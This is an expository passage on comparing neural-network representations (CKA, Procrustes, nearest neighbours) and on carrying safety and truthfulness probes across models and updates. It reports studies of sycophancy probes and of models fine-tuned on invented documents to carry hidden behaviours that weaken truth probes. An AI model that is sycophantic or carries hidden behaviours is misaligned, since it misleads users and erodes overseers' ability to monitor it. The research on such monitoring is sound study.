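The two vectors for each text are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. But ‖XᵀY‖² is 68, and ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √68, so CKA is 1. Procrustes alignment rotates one set of vectors by a quarter turn, which reduces the distance between the two sets to 0. The same rotation converts a probe with weights (1, 0) in network A into one with weights (0, 1) in network B, which gives every text the same score as the original probe.

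Rotations and reflections don't affect either measure. Overall scale doesn't affect CKA, or Procrustes if the researcher first scales X and Y to the same total size. Stretching along one direction does affect both. If network B halved the long direction, so that all four vectors had length 1, CKA would fall to 0.86, although a linear probe could still recover the same properties. An old probe can also fail when CKA is 1. In the example, the untranslated probe (1, 0) would give texts 1 and 2 the same score.

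### When a high score means little

CKA squares the variances, so the largest directions dominate it. Suppose two networks share a direction with variance 100, and each also has a direction with variance 1 that is unrelated to the other network. Their CKA is 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999. Procrustes adds the singular values of XᵀY without squaring them, which gives a similarity of 100/101, or 0.990. When massive activations put 97% of the variance in one direction, CKA depends almost entirely on that direction.

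In 2021 Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt proposed testing whether similarity measures track differences in what networks can do. A good measure should respond to changes that affect a network's abilities, such as the loss of components a probe needs, but not to changes that don't, such as a new random seed. The measures they tested had different weaknesses. Procrustes did surprisingly well, but in some settings every measure failed.

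CKA can also be high for networks with nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA between unrelated activations rises with the ratio of width to number of inputs. If both networks have width d and equal variance in every direction, their CKA on n inputs averages roughly d/(n + d). With a width of 4,096 and 1,024 texts, this gives 0.8. In real activations the participation ratio takes the place of d, so the problem is usually smaller. With the same 1,024 texts, a participation ratio of 50 would give about 0.05.

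Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further, as it does with probes. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 possible pairs between them. Deeper models have more, so they tend to look more alike.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems with a permutation test that shuffles the inputs for one model. If τ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, the calibrated score is (original score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the original score is below τ. When a study reports the best pair of layers, it must apply each shuffle to all layers at once and repeat the search for the best pair.

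### Do models converge on one representation?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models grow and train on more varied tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence was that the better a language model was, the more its activations for captions resembled an image model's activations for the matching pictures.

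Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and captions and 204 pairs of models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours, the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, and does not depend on the models' width. The researchers concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

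You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once, because nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they joined all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also rose with model ability after calibration. The trend weakened for both neighbours and trees when they counted only links of similar length.

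This is good evidence that relations converge more than distances do. However, the tree is less global than it sounds, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. The strictest distance test also gave almost no credit to lengths that differed by only 0.1%.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap in nearest neighbours between image and language models drops as the dataset grows. An item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the test is much stricter on larger datasets. The models agreed well on broad categories but not on the order of items within a category. Richer captions improved agreement only up to a point.

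Captions also introduce error, because each describes only part of a scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrects for this, and the ranking of models changes. With single captions, a 22-million-parameter sentence encoder matched image models better than any 7B language model in the study did. After the correction, it fell behind the Pythia language models on one of the two datasets.

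If two representations had the same shape, it should be possible to match them without knowing which caption belongs to which image. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on five datasets and succeeded only on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The other four included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. Medical images were hardest to match because the directions they shared with text accounted for the smallest share of the variance.

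Models seem to agree increasingly on which things are alike, at least for common kinds of data. Models trained on similar data could agree for that reason alone, so this agreement doesn't show that they are converging on reality.

### Carrying a probe to another model

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tests whether a probe trained on one model works on another, using all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families.

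1. Run 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through both models. Record the last token's activation 60% of the way through each.
2. Subtract each model's mean activation and fit a Procrustes map from the source model to the target.
3. Train a probe on labelled activations from the source model.
4. Map the probe's direction into the target model, and use it there.

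After centring, 600 sentences span at most 599 directions, so the map loses anything outside them. The map also works for models of different widths, although R is then not a full rotation. The table compares the transferred probes with probes trained on the target model. The last column gives the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that remained after transfer.

| Property and type of probe | AUROC, trained on target | AUROC, carried over | Share kept |
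|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request, mean difference | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe or merely unsafe-sounding request, mean difference | 0.98 | 0.97 | 98.8% |
| Hard or easy mathematics problem, mean difference | 0.79 | 0.78 | 94.6% |
| True or false answer, mean difference | 0.87 | 0.82 | 85.6% |
| Sycophancy, mean difference | 0.78 | 0.71 | about 75% |
| Sycophancy, logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.62 | about 38% |

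The first four rows come from 12 of the pairs, and the other 18 gave similar results.

Sycophancy differs from the other properties because it depends on the model as well as the input. The label records whether the target model changes its answer to agree with the user, and the same prompt often received different labels for different models. Cohen's κ between the models' labels was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A probe that perfectly predicted sycophancy in Qwen would therefore still make many mistakes on Llama. On one subset of prompts, these label differences explained 98% of the drop in performance for mean-difference probes. Over all 300 test prompts, they explained only 31%, and the rest came from a poorly translated direction. These shares are rough because the sycophancy test covers only four models and 32 claims.

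Mean-difference probes generally transferred between models better than logistic regression. Alpman and Altun explain this by comparing the models' directions of variation. High-variance directions in one model matched the other model fairly well, but low-variance ones matched badly. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can give low-variance directions large weights, which helps on the source model but hurts on the target. For true and false answers, LDA with almost no shrinkage scored 0.85 on the source model and 0.60 on the target. Choosing the amount of regularisation by accuracy on the source model therefore results in too little regularisation for transfer.

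Aligning the two models more closely did not make the probes transfer better. Alpman and Altun replaced the Procrustes rotation with five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks. These maps predicted the target model's activations for neutral sentences more accurately, with average cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60 for Procrustes, but the transferred probes had a lower median AUROC, at 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.88. Using 20,000 sentences instead of 600 did not reverse the result.

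The flexible maps minimise error on neutral text, and 97.3% of the variance in that text lies in the top quarter of directions. They can therefore shrink the other directions towards zero and lose very little accuracy on that text. Ridge regression shrank the lowest quarter 7.1 times as much as the top quarter. This shrinkage distorts the mathematics probe, because almost 40% of the probe's squared length lies outside the top quarter, whereas a rotation cannot shrink any direction it covers.

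Procrustes did not closely reproduce the target's own probes either. For mathematics problems, the translated direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the direction trained on the target, but kept about 95% of the AUROC above chance. Many different directions can carry the same signal, so a low cosine similarity between two probes doesn't show that one of them has failed.

The practical gain is smaller than it appears in the table. A new probe trained on at most four labelled examples from the target model matched the transferred probe on unsafe requests, and 19 examples were enough for harmful requests, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for mathematics. Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe whenever the original labelled texts are available, and using transfer when the texts have been deleted or cannot be shared. The alarm threshold also has to be set on suitable data.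 When they set it for 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from a different dataset, the transferred probe flagged 31% of the safe but dangerous-sounding requests, and the target model's own probe flagged 27%.

These experiments assumed that layers at the same relative depth correspond. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a network to learn the correspondence for 42 pairs of models. Each target layer matched a band of neighbouring source layers, and restricting each target layer to a single source layer made the map worse. The learned map also transferred hallucination probes better than the alternatives they tested. Their main comparison did not include a Procrustes rotation, so it doesn't contradict the finding that rotations transfer probes best.

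### How much activations change when the model doesn't

Before attributing a difference to an update, researchers need to know how much their measurements vary without one. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum, and on a graphics processor that order can depend on the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on three models by changing only the batch size and the number format.

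In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved the activations at the end of the prompt by about 1% of their length. CKA stayed at 0.995 or higher, but only 95% of each input's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. A 95% neighbour overlap between two versions of a model might therefore reflect only rounding error. Across all the changes in batch size and format, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts changed.

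Rounding matters more once the model starts generating text, because a tiny difference can change which token ranks first when the top scores are nearly tied. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 led to different text within 20 tokens in 25% of cases. Where the texts differed, 12.9% of probe classifications changed, compared with 0.12–0.15% where they matched. Comparisons between model versions should therefore use the same fixed text, not text that each version generates.

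### Measuring the effect of post-training

An updated model starts from the old model's weights, so its coordinates often keep much of their meaning and researchers can try old probes on it directly. They can also measure how much the geometry has changed. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions using the Shesha measure. Shesha computes the cosine distances between every pair of prompts in each version, then defines drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Average drift was 25.1%, compared with 12.9% when measured as 1 minus CKA. For Llama models, the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%.

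Raju concludes that Shesha is about twice as sensitive as CKA, but the two percentages are on different scales, so the larger one isn't evidence of greater sensitivity. Each comparison also used only 50 prompts, which is few enough to inflate CKA. Raju attributes the difference partly to CKA's invariance to rotation, but the drift measure is also invariant, because rotating one model's activations doesn't change any of the cosine distances.

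Raju's tests against performance are more informative. Raju added increasing noise to 26 embedding models and found that the drop in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.927 with Shesha, 0.937 with CKA and 0.935 with Procrustes. The three measures detected small weight changes with AUROCs of 0.990, 0.987 and 0.988, respectively. At a fixed threshold, Procrustes had a false alarm rate of about 40%, compared with 7% for the other two. The nearly equal AUROCs suggest that setting a separate threshold for each measure would remove most of this difference.

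A probe trained on one checkpoint can also stay useful on later ones. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict from OLMo 3's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. A probe trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final base model. Linear probes averaged only 0.58, even when tested on the same checkpoint they were trained on.

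Questions that are hard early in training often remain hard, so the probe may mainly detect difficult questions. A further test by Liu and colleagues supports this suspicion. Adding noise to a model's weights lowered its average score from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe predicted a fall only from 0.52 to 0.46, although it still ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of about 0.76.

In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents to give them hidden behaviours, then applied truth probes fitted to the original models. In Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUROC for telling real things from fiction fell from 0.84 to 0.65. When the team instead trained the update on the base model and then added it to the post-trained one, the AUROC fell only to 0.75. In Llama-3.3-70B, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 throughout.

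The probe's accuracy may have dropped because the truth direction moved and the old probe no longer matches it, or because the model now represents fiction and reality less distinctly. The fine-tuned models began describing invented companies and characters as real, which supports the second explanation. Fitting a new probe to the updated model would help distinguish the two explanations, since it should recover the lost accuracy if the direction has only moved.

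Post-training can also change how a model uses information it already represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but so did simple counts of word sequences, so the probes may have detected only style. The models' answers were poor and often favoured the wrong option. Post-training made them worse, lowering d′ (the gap between the average evidence for the two classes, in standard deviations) by an average of 0.34.

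To locate the source of the change in the answers, Laubrock swapped parts between versions of two models. Combining the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another suggested that the change came from weights in the early layers. From the middle layers on, swapping activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change, but swapping activations at the text itself did not. Post-training had therefore mainly altered how the models turned their representation of the text into an answer.

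The effect can also be positive. Several base models answered badly when asked whether negated statements were true, although probes classified the statements almost perfectly, and post-training corrected the models' answers. In a separate experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved judgments about newspapers and textbooks but reversed them for chat messages. Checking only whether a probe still worked would miss all these changes in behaviour.

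### Dictionaries shared by two models

CKA gives one number for the whole change and doesn't say which features are new. A crosscoder tries to answer that question. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, in which each feature has one activity z but a separate direction for each model, d_A and d_B. A typical loss is

|h_A − ĥ_A|² + |h_B − ĥ_B|² + λ Σ z(|d_A| + |d_B|).

A feature with long directions in both models is shared. A feature whose direction has almost no length in the base model appears to be new in the post-trained one. According to Laubrock, such comparisons suggest that chat training adds much of its new structure at the special tokens that mark conversation turns.

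But the penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a concept has strength 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, and that z is 1 whenever the concept is present. For a true strength a, the length s that minimises (a − s)² + λs is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the lengths are 0 in the base model and 0.8 in the chat model. In the crosscoder, the concept then appears to come from chat training, although the base model already had it in a weaker form.

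The penalty is also the same, z|d_A| + z|d_B|, for one shared feature as for two features that are always active together but each belong to one model. A concept present in both models can therefore appear as one "base-only" and one "chat-only" feature. Limiting the number of active features, as in BatchTopK, discourages this because the pair counts as two. Researchers can also check a supposedly new feature by testing whether its direction in the chat model helps to reconstruct the base model's activations.

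### A reported collapse after one degree of drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that developers must retrain safety classifiers after every model update. They trained logistic regression to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models, then altered the test embeddings to imitate an update. At a drift of σ = 0.02, which they describe as about one degree, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and the classifier often remained confident in its wrong answers.

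The drift was simulated, and its stated size of one degree doesn't match the definition of the noise. Each embedding has length 1 and, in the smaller model, 896 coordinates. The main kind of drift adds an independent random number with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. The length of this noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. The noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so the angle of drift is about arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. A drift of one degree would need a standard deviation of only about 0.0006.

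The researchers also tested two other kinds of drift, which really are small at σ = 0.02.

| Simulated drift | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Effect on AUROC expected from the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every coordinate | about 31° | a substantial fall |
| The same vector of length σ added to every embedding | about 1° | almost none |
| The same approximate rotation of every embedding, by σ × 90° | about 2° | probably small |

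Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift reduced AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest size tested. This is unexpected for a fixed shift v, which changes each score from w·z + b to w·z + b + σ(w·v). The extra term is the same for every comment, so it doesn't change their order, and AUROC depends only on order. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards makes little difference. Accuracy could fall because the old threshold is now in the wrong place, but AUROC should barely change.

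The noise doesn't fully explain the collapse either. The paper reports that AUROC fell by less than 5% at σ = 0.01. If the scores are roughly normal and the fall was from 0.85 to 0.80, doubling the noise should lower the AUROC to about 0.72, not 0.50. The appendix attributes the collapse to a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, but at that ratio noise would reverse a typical verdict only about 5% of the time.

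Performance fell to chance almost regardless of the kind of drift, which suggests a common cause other than the drift as defined. The code may have applied the changes on a different scale, or processed the altered embeddings differently from the training data. These explanations are guesses, but a fixed shift that preserves the order of the scores cannot by itself produce the reported result.

Khatri's measurements also make it unlikely that one degree of drift is generally catastrophic. Rounding moved activations by about 1% of their length, an angle of up to 0.6 degrees, and changed fewer than one verdict in 1,000. A change of the same size could do more harm if it were aimed along a probe's direction.

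Sahoo and colleagues also claim that instruction tuning makes toxic comments about 20% harder to separate from harmless ones. They compare a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference could come from size. They acknowledge that their simulated drift may not resemble real updates. Nutter and colleagues studied real updates, which lowered the accuracy of old probes by anything from almost nothing to a great deal, so developers need to test old probes on labelled examples after each update.
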